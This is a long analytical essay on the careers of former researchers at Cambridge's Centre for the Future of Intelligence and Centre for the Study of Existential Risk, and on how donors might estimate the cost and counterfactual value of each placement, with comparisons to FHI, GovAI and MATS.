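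Joining an AI company may make it harder to take part in international advisory work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) lists a writing group of about two dozen people, none of whom gives a frontier AI developer as an employer. The group includes Stix and Elizabeth Seger, another former CFI researcher. The organisers may have deliberately left out company staff, or none may have been available. Either way, Stix was able to do this work after moving to an evaluator, which would have been less likely if she had moved to DeepMind.

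### Evaluators have conflicts too

Apollo doesn't build frontier models, but it needs access to them. A developer that dislikes a report could give the next evaluation to someone else, which gives Apollo a reason to be gentle. In 2026 Apollo became a public benefit corporation, which can make profits but commits itself to a stated public purpose. It now offers a tool called Watcher that monitors coding agents for dangerous behaviour. The more people worry about such agents, the more of them will want the tool, so Apollo also has a reason to be alarming. There is no reason to expect these opposing incentives to cancel out.

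The data-gathering that led to Epoch did not require developers' permission, because anyone can read published papers. Sevilla's CV lists $8.8 million in grants to Epoch from the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023, so Epoch also had a large source of money outside the AI companies. Because it worked independently of developers, it could count only what they disclosed or what its staff could estimate.

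In November 2026 Apollo Research proposed a compromise called embedded evaluation. Outside evaluators would get deep and lasting access to a developer's systems, then report publicly on whether the developer's safety claims are accurate. They could see much of what an insider sees and still have an outsider's freedom to talk about it. They would also be in daily contact with the people they assess, and some might come to think like employees. I think this is still better than relying on employees alone, provided the developer can't edit the report.

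### What a dual appointment changes

Shevlin's arrangement weakens the argument about lost expertise. He has supervised more than 30 master's dissertations since 2023 and still runs CFI's educational programme, so Cambridge students can learn from him in a way they can't from McGill. But CFI lost him as director of a research programme, and presumably lost much of his research time.

The second job might strengthen the argument about influence, because someone with a university post to fall back on can more easily disagree with a manager or resign. A part-time post is only a partial safety net, but it is more than most of his DeepMind colleagues have. He can also bring in outside research and critics that a product team might otherwise never encounter.

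The conflict of interest gets worse in one respect, because it now reaches into the university. Shevlin's CV lists courses he has designed and taught on the ethics of large language models and on AI safety, both of which cover the conduct of companies like Google. A student who wants to write a dissertation attacking Gemini might choose a safer topic if Shevlin were the likely supervisor, even if he would welcome the criticism. He has also sat on hiring committees for ten teaching staff, and a candidate known for criticising Google could reasonably wonder whether he would be impartial on a future one.

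Shevlin's links with Google go back to at least 2022, when the company made him a personal gift of $50,000 for work on language models and empathy. Shanahan's two posts show that CFI had accepted a similar arrangement at a partner university years before. Avin, by contrast, was seconded to the AI Security Institute, a government body that doesn't sell AI models, and was due to come back. Nobody has announced an end date for Shevlin's job at DeepMind.

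Shevlin's conflict of interest could push him either way. Google might prefer to hear that its models can't be conscious, because a conscious product could bring moral and perhaps legal duties, but an AI that seems to have an inner life might attract more users. Shevlin has a forthcoming reply to the neuroscientist Anil Seth about the possibility of machine consciousness. If he later changed his mind in either direction, someone could attribute it to his employer, and he would have trouble proving them wrong.

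Cambridge and DeepMind could address some of this by contract. Shevlin could stay out of marking and hiring decisions that involve Google, and the university could publish how he divides his time. His CV already lists both jobs at the top, which covers basic disclosure. The most important term is probably the one governing whether DeepMind can stop him from publishing a paper in his Cambridge role. Neither his CV nor Varsity's article mentions such a rule.

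## Moves to university posts

In an early 2023 job advert, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) said that former staff had found "tenure and other positions" at Toronto, Glasgow, the London School of Economics (LSE) and Oxford. Three of the four universities have an obvious match among CFI's former researchers.

### The people behind CFI's claim

The Toronto post is almost certainly Karina Vold's. She became a postdoc at CFI in 2017, when a philosopher who worked on AI still got quizzical looks (Segal 2025, *In the mind of the machine*). At Toronto she works on the philosophy and ethics of AI. She also has some interest in the extreme risks that CSER studies, and has said she wants to study longer-term dangers from advanced systems, including conscious ones (Future of Life Institute, *Karina Vold*). In 2022 the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences gave her an early-career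 fellowship, which it lists under alignment (Schmidt Sciences, *Karina Vold*).

Ali Boyle led the Atlas of Intelligences project in CFI's Kinds of Intelligence programme. LSE (2022) announced that she would start there that September as an assistant professor of philosophy. She is now an associate professor, and according to LSE's *Ali Boyle* her main project is about whether episodic memory, the detailed recall of events from one's own past, is unique to humans.

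John Zerilli is probably the researcher who went to Oxford. He worked as a lawyer for three years before taking a doctorate in cognitive science and philosophy. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's page *John Zerilli*, he was a research fellow there and then a Leverhulme Trust Fellow at Oxford, so the Leverhulme Trust presumably funded both jobs. He then took a post in AI, data and the rule of law at Edinburgh, and is now a senior lecturer in digital law at King's College London.

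Nobody obvious fits the Glasgow post.

The word "tenure" seems too strong. Vold was still an assistant professor in April 2025, a rank that usually comes before tenure in North America. Boyle had been at LSE for less than six months when the job advert closed. Zerilli's Oxford fellowship was the kind of research post that normally ends after a few years. Unless the person at Glasgow had tenure, CFI may have meant jobs that could lead to it. *Karina Vold*, an entry in the University of Toronto's media directory, lists her as an associate professor, so she may have tenure by now, although the philosophy department's page still lists her as an assistant professor.

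### Other university careers

Kanta Dihal, another former CFI researcher, joined Imperial College London in March 2023, days after the advert closed. She is now an associate professor of science communication and studies the stories different cultures tell about science and technology, according to Imperial's web page *Dr Kanta Dihal*. Rune Nyrup left CFI for Aarhus University in Denmark in September 2023.

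Beth Singler, an anthropologist who studies religious and social responses to AI, is an assistant professor at Zurich. She has been an associate fellow of CFI since 2016, but she doesn't belong on the list because she was an affiliate rather than a member of staff. According to the career history published by the University of Zurich, her Cambridge jobs were at the Faraday Institute for Religion and Science and then at Homerton College.

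Adrian Currie, at Exeter, is the only former CSER researcher confirmed to hold an academic post outside Cambridge. Seven other former research associates on CSER's alumni list may plausibly be academics too: Tatsuya Amano, Bonnie Wintle, Asaf Tzachor, Julius Weitzdörfer, Alex McLaughlin, Yang Liu and Sabin Roman. The current posts of the first six have not been checked, and a brief search did not find Roman's. If all seven work in universities, universities would easily be the most common destination for CSER's alumni.

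| Person | Centre | Present post | Present subject | Mainly AI safety, governance, evaluation or ethics? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karina Vold | CFI | Associate professor, Toronto (assistant, by one account) | Philosophy and ethics of AI | Yes |
| Rune Nyrup | CFI | Associate professor, Aarhus | Ethics of AI, explainability | Yes |
| John Zerilli | CFI | Senior lecturer, King's College London | Digital law, AI governance | Yes |
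| Kanta Dihal | CFI | Associate professor, Imperial | Stories about science and technology | Borderline |
| Ali Boyle | CFI | Associate professor, LSE | Animal and artificial minds, memory | No |
| Adrian Currie | CSER | Senior lecturer, Exeter | Philosophy of science | No |

All six posts are probably permanent, or close to it. British universities usually give senior lecturers and associate professors open-ended contracts, and associate professors at North American universities usually have tenure. This is a guess based on job titles, and Vold's title is uncertain.

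Three of the six still work mainly on AI questions relevant to a safety or ethics funder, and a fourth could arguably be counted with them. None of the six works mainly on existential risk.

It is harder to say how many returned to their original discipline, because CFI mostly hired people to apply their discipline to AI. Vold arrived as a philosopher and remains one, but her subject is AI. Zerilli has returned to law, his first profession, but still works on AI. Boyle studies much the same questions about nonhuman minds as she did at CFI. Only Currie has clearly returned to an earlier subject, though he has continued part of his CSER work.

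### Two philosophers of science

Currie and Nyrup make a good comparison because they started from the same discipline.

Nyrup's doctorate at Durham examined how scientists form hypotheses and decide which to pursue. *Curriculum Vitae* (Nyrup, 2024) lists him as a postdoc at CFI from 2017 to 2020 and a senior research fellow there until 2023. He worked on bias and transparency in AI, especially in medicine. If a program flags a shadow on a scan as cancer, the doctor may want to know which part of the image set it off, the patient how often it is wrong, and a regulator whether it does worse on some groups of people. A philosopher can help by asking what each of them would need from an explanation, since one that satisfies one person may be useless to another.

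The Institute of Continuing Education, Cambridge's adult-education arm, also says he took part in joint CFI projects that surveyed existing approaches to AI ethics and proposed new directions. One of these was presumably the report that Jess Whittlestone led.

Rune Nyrup is still working on the ethics of AI and explainability, which Aarhus University listed as his current research when he moved there (*Rune Nyrup joins the Centre for Science Studies as associate professor*). The Centre for Science Studies is part of the mathematics department, where he teaches ethics and the theory of science to computer science students. At the end of 2025, the university's newspaper, *Omnibus*, asked researchers about the year's developments in their fields and chose Nyrup for AI.

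Currie came to CSER with an interest in geology, palaeontology and archaeology. In all three, the evidence is thin and nobody can rerun the event. The same is true of human extinction, so his old subject was useful to CSER from the start. Templeton's first grant paid for his post, which was about how the culture of science affects people's ability to foresee and prevent rare disasters.

Adrian Currie stayed for two years. In *Meet the researcher Adrian Currie*, an interview that CRASSH, a Cambridge humanities centre, published as he was leaving, he lists a special issue of the journal *Futures* on existential and catastrophic risk, a radio programme, a paper on comparing minds across species, and a book. He had worried about working across so many disciplines and was pleased to find that it could work.

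At Exeter, he invites doctoral students to work with him on explanation and evidence, the deep past, philosophical methods and the social structure of science. Existential risk isn't one of his supervision topics, but his university page mentions an interest in how to organise scientific communities so that they are creative. That interest comes fairly directly from his years at Cambridge, which the page lists among the places where he has studied and taught. He planned to spend his first year at Exeter on a Templeton-funded project about creativity with CFI's Marta Halina.

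Currie also applied the idea to CSER's own field in a chapter on existential risk studies. He argues that the study of unprecedented events needs creative research, but a scientific culture built around competition and productivity encourages conservative work. He wants the field to change its standards and incentives so that researchers can draw on many disciplines and take opportunities as they come. The argument applies rather well to fixed-term postdocs, because someone who has a year left on a contract and needs a lectureship has a strong reason to write safe papers that reviewers in their home discipline will accept.

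Time at the centres may explain much of the difference between the two careers. In six years Nyrup could build a record in AI ethics to support his job applications. Two years is seldom enough for that, especially given how long journals take to publish papers, so Currie probably got the Exeter job largely for his philosophy of science. The centres' funding fits this explanation, since CFI had a ten-year grant while the Templeton money behind Currie's post lasted three years. Demand must have mattered too, since many universities need someone to teach ethics to computer scientists and very few need a specialist in human extinction.

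### Staying at Cambridge

People who stayed at Cambridge tell a funder something different, because the centres themselves can create the jobs.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has stayed the longest. CSaP's *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh* says that he led the setup of CSER from 2013 to 2015, ran its major research projects until 2020, and was acting director from 2021 to 2023. He now directs AI:FAR from a post at CFI. His move from CSER was a small one, because AI:FAR had always been a joint programme of the two centres. His doctorate was in genome evolution, but he now works on governing the most capable AI systems and on cooperation with researchers in China. He also co-chairs the governance programme of the World AI Conference.

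John Burden now appears to work at Prolific, a company that recruits people to take part in research and to evaluate AI. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, February 2026), a paper on testing whether AI models behave well under pressure, lists Prolific as his only affiliation, and Prolific calls him one of its researchers. His page at the Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA) still gives him a leading role at CFI and a research post at CSER, but it is out of date, since CSER had listed him among its alumni by January 2025. He is also missing from the Institute for Technology and Humanity's May 2026 staff list, though that list has gaps.

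Burden has almost certainly left but still does much the same work. Counted by main employer, he moves from the university row of CSER's tally to the row for AI companies and evaluators. Currie replaces him there, so the university total stays at four.

Shahar Avin, who went on secondment to the AI Security Institute, is an assistant research professor at CSER. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Academic staff* list gives the same title to Eleanor Drage, Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska at CFI, and to Lorenzo Pacchiardi and Jonnie Penn. These six posts may suggest that the centres started offering long-term jobs after joining the institute.

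A professorial title may mean much less than it suggests. In November 2025 CFI's people page listed many senior research fellows and no assistant research professors. Six months later the institute's list had six assistant research professors and no senior research fellows, so the university appears to have renamed a grade. A professorial title doesn't guarantee a long contract either. In 2023 CFI advertised for an associate teaching professor to work half-time, initially for three years.

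The Institute for Technology and Humanity announced six new assistant professorships, two in each of its three centres. These posts look more secure, because assistant professors at Cambridge usually become permanent after probation. CSER's went to Alex Marcoci and Charlotte Hammer, an infectious disease researcher who had been an affiliate. CFI's went to Dorian Peters and Lucius Caviola. Of these four, only Marcoci is known to have been a postdoc at either centre.

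He got the job after leaving. His University of Nottingham page shows that he moved there from CSER as an assistant professor of politics and kept a CSER affiliation while he was away. One case is limited evidence, but a postdoc at the centres who wants a faculty job there might do well to get one somewhere else first. Universities often promote people this way, which has the advantage that another department has already judged their work. Hiring this way also means that the institute's growth has so far given the centres' own postdocs few permanent jobs.

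### Teaching the next cohort

Unlike most of the early postdocs, the new faculty have to teach. By early 2023 CFI had two master's degrees, an established Master of Studies (MSt) and a recently launched MPhil, and wanted someone to develop a doctoral programme. CSER has its own MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience. Marcoci directs it, according to *Dr Alexandru Marcoci*, his profile on Cambridge Advance Online, the university's website for online courses.

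An MPhil at Cambridge normally takes about a year of full-time study. An MSt is part-time and takes about two years, so students can keep their jobs. For example, an official who buys AI systems for a health service could study how such systems fail and write a dissertation about one she is responsible for. In both degrees, students usually take courses before writing a supervised dissertation. Doctoral students spend three or four years on one thesis, so each supervisor can train far fewer of them.

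CFI divides teaching and student advising among many people. Its November 2025 page lists five teaching fellows and five researchers who are also student advisors. Penn teaches on the MSt alongside his research post, and Henry Shevlin still teaches part-time.

Master's courses could soon matter more than postdocs as a source of people. CSER's alumni list took more than nine years to reach 29 names, and a course with 30 students would produce more graduates than that in one year. Graduates have had much less training than postdocs, and many will return to their previous jobs. But student fees come in every year, which is valuable to CFI now that its ten years of Leverhulme money are over. Researchers who mark essays and supervise dissertations also have less time for research.

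Former postdocs also teach elsewhere. Dihal directs Imperial's master's in science communication, and John Zerilli of King's College London says he runs an online master's in digital law. Nyrup's students at Aarhus may be the most important audience, because some will go on to build AI systems and might never choose an ethics course. Aarhus would probably have found someone else to teach them if he hadn't applied, though perhaps someone who knew less about AI.

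### Whether the subject has taken root

One can read these careers as evidence that a new subject has become established in universities. When CFI opened, Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped that the best people could expect lasting careers in the subject, and several of CFI's early researchers now have them. Outside funders have also supported them. Schmidt Sciences gave Zerilli and Vold fellowships in the same year, and its page *John Zerilli* lists his under governance.

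A less flattering reading is that donors who wanted to protect humanity's future paid for a few years of fairly ordinary academic careers. Currie was a philosopher of science before joining CSER and still is. Boyle studied at Cambridge from her first degree to her doctorate, held a college fellowship there, and might well have got a post at LSE without CFI. Academics with permanent jobs can also choose their own research topics, so donors can't be sure they will keep working on AI.

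A reasonable test is whether a department would seek the same expertise if the person left. Job titles give some indication. King's would presumably replace a senior lecturer in digital law with another. Exeter could replace Currie with a philosopher of physics, and Toronto could also fill Vold's post with someone who has a different specialty, although demand for courses on AI makes that less likely.

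By this test the ethics and law of AI have become established subjects, and the careers of CFI's former staff are part of the evidence. The evidence that existential risk has done so is weaker. The clearest posts in that subject are the assistant professorships in global risk at CSER itself and the professorship that Carl Feinberg endowed there. A subject with permanent posts only where its founders set it up still depends heavily on them. Finding out where Amano, Wintle and the other five went could change this assessment, but only if some of them were hired to work on catastrophic risk. If all seven had careers like Currie's, that would strongly support the second reading of CSER's record.

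Donors would also disagree about what counts as a good result. The Leverhulme Trust asked for bold thinking about AI in general, so by its standard an AI ethicist with a permanent job in Denmark is a good result. Jaan Tallinn, who gave money because he feared that AI could cause a catastrophe, might see little connection between that fear and a philosopher's work on how to explain a medical program, even though universities list both topics under AI ethics.

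## What each placement cost and how much credit the centres can claim

Two donors could agree on where every former researcher went and still disagree by a factor of ten about what each career cost them. They would disagree mostly about what the researchers would have done without Cambridge, which nobody has measured.

### The formula

The cost of one additional placement is:

(F × t) / (N × c)

F is the funding, and t is the share of it that a donor charges to training instead of research. N is the number of AI-relevant placements, counting only each person's first job after leaving, and c is the chance that a placement would not have happened without the centre. F × t is the money spent on training, and N × c is the number of placements the centre probably caused.

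Suppose, using invented figures, that F is £10 million, t is 0.3 and N is 10, so the donor spent £3 million on training. If c is 0.2, the centre caused two of the ten placements, at a cost of £1.5 million each. If c is 0.5, it caused five, at £0.6 million each. If c is 0.05, it caused half a placement on average, at £6 million per placement.

A donor who is unsure about c should average its possible values first, then work out the cost per additional placement. If 0.05 and 0.5 are equally likely, the average is 0.275, which means 2.75 additional placements for £3 million, or about £1.1 million each. This is a better estimate than the £3.3 million the donor would get by averaging the costs for the two values, £6 million and £0.6 million.

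The value of t is partly a choice, because postdocs learn to research AI policy by doing it, so there is no separate training budget to look up. A donor who would have funded the research anyway can set t close to zero and treat the careers as a free extra. A donor who cared only about careers should set t to 1, which would raise the £1.5 million in the illustration to £5 million.

### The cost with the placements traced so far

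At least eight people went from the centres to AI-relevant posts: Jess Whittlestone, Matthijs Maas, Elizabeth Seger, Charlotte Stix, John Burden, Karina Vold, Rune Nyrup and John Zerilli. Zerilli's first post was a fellowship at Oxford, which was probably about AI, judging by his later jobs. Three others are doubtful cases. Haydn Belfield's job at Google DeepMind hasn't been confirmed first-hand, Ryan Burnell held other research posts before he joined DeepMind, and Kanta Dihal's subject is only partly AI ethics. Henry Shevlin and Shahar Avin don't count because they haven't left.

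CFI's ten-year grant and the publicly known grants to CSER add up to about £14.5 million, at $1.30 to the pound. This total includes whatever CFI's partners at Oxford, Imperial and Berkeley spent, but leaves out several gifts to CSER of unknown size, so it could be too high or too low.

| Inputs, with t at 0.3 | c = 0.05 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration: £10 million, 10 placements | £6 million | £1.5 million | £0.6 million |
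| Eight traced placements, £14.5 million | £10.9 million | £2.7 million | £1.1 million |
| Eleven placements, including the doubtful ones | £7.9 million | £2.0 million | £0.8 million |

Doubling F or t doubles the answer, and doubling N or c halves it. The input with the widest plausible range, in proportional terms, therefore matters most. The next table varies one input at a time, starting from F = £14.5 million, t = 0.3, N = 8 placements and c = 0.2. The ranges are rough guesses, except for the upper figure for N, which assumes that the three doubtful people and all 17 people still untraced on CSER's alumni list took AI-relevant jobs.

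| Input | Range | Cost per additional placement |
|---|---|---|
| Funding (F) | £9.5 million to £20 million | £1.8 million to £3.8 million |
| Share charged to training (t) | 0.1 to 0.5 | £0.9 million to £4.5 million |
| AI-relevant placements (N) | 28 down to 8 | £0.8 million to £2.7 million |
| Chance the centre made the difference (c) | 0.5 down to 0.05 | £1.1 million to £10.9 million |

So the answer depends most on c, and tracing the missing people would help less than finding out whether Cambridge changed the careers of those already traced. CSER taken alone is the exception, because only three of its 29 alumni are known to have AI-relevant placements and 17 are untraced. If c is 0.2, its cost per placement could be between about £340,000, if all 17 went into AI-relevant work, and £2.3 million, if none did. The true figure is probably nearer the top of that range, because CSER hired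 many people to work on subjects other than AI.

### Whose careers the centres changed

The chance that the centres caused a placement differs from person to person, and N × c is the sum of these chances. Stix had already worked at the European Commission, so her chance might be 0.1. Nyrup built his record in AI ethics at CFI, so his might be 0.5. If the other six average 0.3, the chances add up to 2.4 of the eight placements, or about £1.8 million for each placement the centres caused. Someone who knew these people well might give very different chances.

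Some people would have reached the same job without Cambridge, but later. In a 2024 survey of alumni of MATS, a fellowship that trains people to do AI safety research, 10% said the fellowship had brought forward a publication by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. One could count a head start as a fraction of a placement, so two extra years in a twenty-year career would be a tenth. But in a field that changes this fast, two years at the right moment could be worth much more.

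Surveys of alumni are a weak way to estimate c. In the same MATS survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, but "possibly" might mean a one-in-ten chance. Only 46% of alumni replied, and those who had done well may have been more likely to reply. The centres could get better evidence cheaply by asking each new recruit, before the job starts, what they would have done if Cambridge had turned them down and whether they had other offers. Recruits don't yet know how their careers will turn out, so hindsight can't bias their answers.

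Even if we knew exactly what would have happened otherwise, we would still have to decide how to divide the credit. Suppose a researcher needed both a Cambridge post and a separate grant to get into AI policy. Without either one she would have done something else, so both funders can truthfully say that they made the difference. If each reports one additional placement, they count the same career twice. Splitting the credit equally is a reasonable fix.

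The formula can also give the centres too little credit. Suppose a researcher had offers from CSER and from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, and either job would have led her into AI governance. The formula gives no credit to whichever institute she chose, because she would otherwise have gone to the other. Yet if neither had existed, she might have become a management consultant. A donor who funded both should therefore ask what would have happened without either.

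For many real careers, several organisations could claim some of the credit. Whittlestone's earlier employers and the Long-Term Future Fund could each claim some for hers. MATS could claim some for the job that Stix, who came from CFI, now holds at Apollo Research. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, says the company "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", in a testimonial that Ryan Kidd of MATS quoted when raising money. FHI could claim some credit for CSER, because Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who set CSER up, was FHI's administrator.

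Short fellowships make double counting more likely, because people often do more than one. *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 people from nine programmes, found that over 10% went on to another fellowship. Among fellows of ERA, the programme for junior researchers, 29.8% did another fellowship before or after.

### What a price per placement leaves out

The formula gives a research assistant's first job the same weight as Whittlestone's appointment as head of AI policy at CLTR. Seniority would be a poor basis for weighting placements, because a junior official who drafts a rule on testing AI models may have more effect than a professor whose papers nobody in government reads.

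One attempt to estimate the effect directly appears in *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, an online discussion about how to judge charities that try to improve the long-term future. A commenter estimated the value of a year's research by the average MATS scholar. The commenter assumed that 3,000 person-years of work had solved 1% of the alignment problem, and that solving all of it was half of what humanity needed to get through the arrival of advanced AI safely. Half of 1%, divided by 3,000, is less than two millionths of a good outcome per year of research. The commenter called the estimate terrible but better than nothing. Another replied that the uncertainties were so large that a final number would mislead donors who didn't know the field. Both seem right, and the estimate is useful mainly because readers can see which assumption to dispute.

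The commenter also expected the average to be much higher than the typical case, because a few researchers do most of the valuable work. If nine of ten placements each do one unit of good and the tenth does 50, the average is 5.9 units, but most donors who paid for one placement would have got one unit. Whether the centre caused the tenth placement then matters far more than whether it caused the other nine, and a single value of c for all ten doesn't show this.

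The benefit of a placement also depends on who would otherwise have had the job. If CLTR hadn't hired Whittlestone, it would presumably have hired someone else, so the public gains only the difference between the two. That difference may be small for a popular junior job and large for a job that hardly anyone can do. Whittlestone would also have done something else, which might have been nearly as useful.

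Finally, a placement can do harm. According to MATS, three alumni of its early programmes said they were working on AI capabilities, and two of them described jobs at Anthropic in pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a huge amount of data. A donor who thinks AI is advancing too fast might subtract these placements, and Matthew McGill's move from CFI to DeepMind, instead of leaving them out. If a centre caused one helpful placement and one equally harmful one, the donor got no net benefit for the money, but a price per placement wouldn't show that.

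### Judging a centre by its best outcomes

Some donors expect most of their grants to achieve little and hope that a few will succeed spectacularly, an approach often called hits-based giving. Suppose such a donor makes 20 grants of £1 million. Eighteen achieve nothing, one does £5 million worth of good and one does £60 million worth. The median grant achieves nothing, but together the grants do £65 million worth of good for £20 million. It would be a mistake to judge this record by its median, or to stop making such grants because 90% of them failed.

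The same reasoning applies to the people a centre hires. FHI's record looks very different without its best-known researchers. After a period there, Jan Leike helped to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that every major large language model now relies on it. Leike later led alignment research at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. Another FHI researcher, Owain Evans, worked with two junior scholars on a test of AI models' truthfulness that major developers still use. A donor who thinks these two made AI much safer could reasonably consider the whole institute a bargain, even if everyone else there had achieved nothing, but one who thinks Leike's method mainly helped companies to sell chatbots would regret supporting his career.

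The Cambridge centres' best outcomes so far are probably Whittlestone's work at CLTR and Avin's role in the government's grant programme. CSER gets no credit for Avin under the formula, because a secondment doesn't count as a placement.

However, judging a centre by its most successful researchers overstates its effect, because almost any group of able people will include a few who do well. Suppose a centre hires 30 people, each of whom would have had a 5% chance of becoming influential without it. If the centre makes no difference, the chance that at least one of them becomes influential is 79%. If it doubles everyone's chances to 10%, that rises only to 96%. One influential researcher is therefore weak evidence that a centre improved its researchers' prospects.

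Counting all the successes is more informative. In the same example, the chance of three or more influential people is 19% if the centre makes no difference and 59% if it doubles each hire's chance of becoming influential. Someone has to define success in advance, since otherwise a centre can widen the definition until enough people qualify. The count also requires a full list of those hired, which CFI hasn't published.

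A donor can also ask whether the centre's leaders made an unusual choice. If they hired someone other institutes had rejected, and that person did very well, the centre deserves more credit than if it had outbid three rivals for an obviously strong candidate. FHI seems to have taken such risks deliberately. Sandberg writes that it used two- or three-year contracts partly so that it could take a chance on people who might not work out.

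### Nuño Sempere's review of CSER

Nuño Sempere, a reviewer outside Cambridge, tried to judge CSER's researchers directly in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021), before most of the careers described here had developed. He skimmed the past research of the people on CSER's website and sorted them by how well their work matched his own priorities for the long-term future. He judged about 5 to be aligned and about 14 to be unaligned or unproductive, and was uncertain about 4. CSER also had six support staff.

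By this count only 22% of the researchers were doing work that Sempere clearly valued, or 39% if all the uncertain cases turned out well. He thought CSER had a small group of strong researchers but too many working on things he didn't particularly care about. He liked the plans of a parliamentary group on future generations, but his doubts about CSER made him hesitant about how close the group was to it.

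Sempere quoted in his review an objection from commenters that the assessment was "almost unfairly subjective", and invited readers to go through the team page with their own values. He had labelled the section an "unmitigated inside view", meaning roughly his own impression, not adjusted for what other people thought. He also warned against using any of his evaluations for real decisions, and noted that one of his earlier posts had significant errors about at least three of the ten items it assessed.

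The objection is fair, but a subjective review can still be useful to a donor who shares the reviewer's values. A bigger problem is that Sempere put "unaligned" and "unproductive" in one group. An excellent researcher on climate risk and an idle researcher on AI could both have been in that group, and a donor would want to treat them very differently. He also didn't say who was in which group, so nobody can check his individual judgements.

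Later careers support part of his view. Of the people at CSER in 2021, Whittlestone and Maas went on to AI policy think tanks, Avin helped to run the government's grant programme, Ó hÉigeartaigh directs AI:FAR, and Belfield has probably joined DeepMind. This fits the idea of a small group with strong prospects in AI governance, although these may not be the five people he had in mind. The evidence is also not fully independent, because CLTR and the Institute for Law & AI care about many of the same long-term risks as Sempere, and their hiring partly reflects those priorities.

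The careers are harder to reconcile with the idea that most of the other researchers were unproductive. Clarissa Rios Rojas's work on biological disarmament, Ellen Quigley's on responsible investment and Luke Kemp's book are all good results by the standard of CSER's broader remit, though Sempere may still think they do little for the long-term future.

### Alumni of FHI, GovAI and MATS

Other programmes have published more about their alumni than CSER or CFI, though none has published everything the formula needs.

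| Programme | Usual stay | Published outcome | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI, 2005 to 2024 | Two or three years at first | No count of destinations | About £22 million in known awards, much of it unspent | Sandberg |
| GovAI | Three months, or one year for Research Scholars | About 60% in a longer-term AI governance role a year after the fellowship | $11.9 million in 2025, including research | GovAI |
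| MATS | About ten weeks | 80% of pre-2025 alumni working in AI safety or security | $40,800 for each extra fellow in 2026 | Kidd; MATS |

FHI is the closest match to the Cambridge centres because it was a university institute that employed researchers on short contracts. It had about 40 staff at its peak. Its largest award was £13.3 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2018. Much of it remained unspent because Oxford's philosophy faculty had little capacity to process appointments and froze FHI's hiring in 2020. Dividing £22 million by the number of people who left would therefore overstate the cost per person.

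The freeze also shows how a count of placements can mislead. Sandberg blames the freeze for the loss of FHI's lead researchers and many promising junior ones, who then built careers elsewhere. These departures added to FHI's list of successful alumni while destroying the institute. Even before the freeze, FHI offered a contract extension to only about 30% of the people it hired, so its alumni include people it chose not to keep as well as those who left for something better.

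GovAI, once part of FHI, left Oxford University in 2021. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), most of the alumni who hadn't settled into a longer-term AI governance role after a year were in graduate education, temporary roles or other fields, including other kinds of AI safety work. GovAI has built its first full database of alumni careers, which should make its future figures more reliable.

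Applying the formula to GovAI gives a rough comparison. GovAI had 81 three-month fellows in 2025 (74 by another count in the same report), and if 60% of the 81 settle in the field, it made about 49 placements. With 30% of the $11.9 million charged to training (t = 0.3) and c at 0.2, each additional placement costs about $365,000, or £280,000. The Cambridge figure with the same t and c is £2.7 million, nearly ten times as much.

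That gap depends heavily on assuming the same c for both. A three-month GovAI fellowship might change a career less often than a three-year Cambridge postdoc. If c is 0.05 for the fellowship and 0.5 for the postdoc, both cost about £1.1 million per additional placement. Nobody knows whether the true values are that far apart, so the comparison doesn't show that GovAI is better value. GovAI's published record does make its case easier to check, though.

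MATS is simpler to cost because nearly all of its spending is on training. Each extra fellow costs $40,800 and 80% of alumni stay in the field, so each placement costs $51,000 before adjusting for c, or about $255,000 if c is 0.2. Because these figures are based on the cost of an extra fellow, they may leave out some of MATS's fixed costs, whereas the Cambridge figure is an average over everything the centres spent.

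The 80% figure has been stable. Kidd gave it when MATS had 446 alumni, and MATS gave it again in mid-2026, after training more than 500 researchers. Some of its older results look less impressive. MATS reported that, of the scholars who stayed for an extension in spring 2024, 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months and another 22% were doing some related work.

The cost per placement also depends on what counts as work. In the 2024 survey, 49% of respondents were working or interning on alignment or on keeping AI systems under control, while another 29% were doing alignment research independently. An independent researcher on a short grant has no employer, so wouldn't count as a placement in the Cambridge tally. Using 49% instead of 80% raises the cost per placement, at the same c, from about $255,000 to $416,000.

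MATS also surveyed its alumni in 2025 about what they had gained: 32 people mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. According to the analysis published by MATS, connections and credentials mattered more than skills, though skills were the most common single answer. The analysis treats the results as an upper bound because successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply. Cambridge has published nothing similar, so it is unknown whether former postdocs would put skills or the Cambridge name first.

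### Why a postdoc and a short fellowship are hard to compare

A three-year postdoc lasts about 15 times as long as a ten-week fellowship, and most of that time goes on research for the employer. A donor to CSER or CFI paid for reports, papers and advice to governments as well as researchers' careers. MATS fellows also publish papers, but judging MATS only by its papers would miss most of its purpose.

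Cambridge may cost less per month than MATS. The known grants to CSER come to about £155,000 for each person on its alumni list. If the average stay was three years, that is about £4,300 ($5,600) a month. MATS's autumn 2026 fellowship offers a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for computing, plus housing, meals and travel. The CSER figure is very rough, because the grants also paid for people who are still there and several gifts aren't public. Still, much of the difference in cost per placement probably comes from how long people stay.

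Fellows and postdocs also start at different career stages. In MATS's 2024 survey, 40% of respondents had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, 40% a master's and 20% a doctorate. Postdocs normally already have a doctorate. They are closer to a senior job, so their next post may matter more, but they have also had longer to settle on a subject, which could make them harder to redirect. A fellowship may more easily change the plans of a 23-year-old who hasn't chosen a field.

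GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025, the year it took 81 fellows. People who win a place against such competition would probably have had good prospects without it, which suggests a low c. Hundreds of unsuccessful applicants may also have been able to do almost as well, in which case employers could easily have filled the same jobs. CSER and CFI haven't published application figures, so it is hard to say whether their postdocs faced similar odds.

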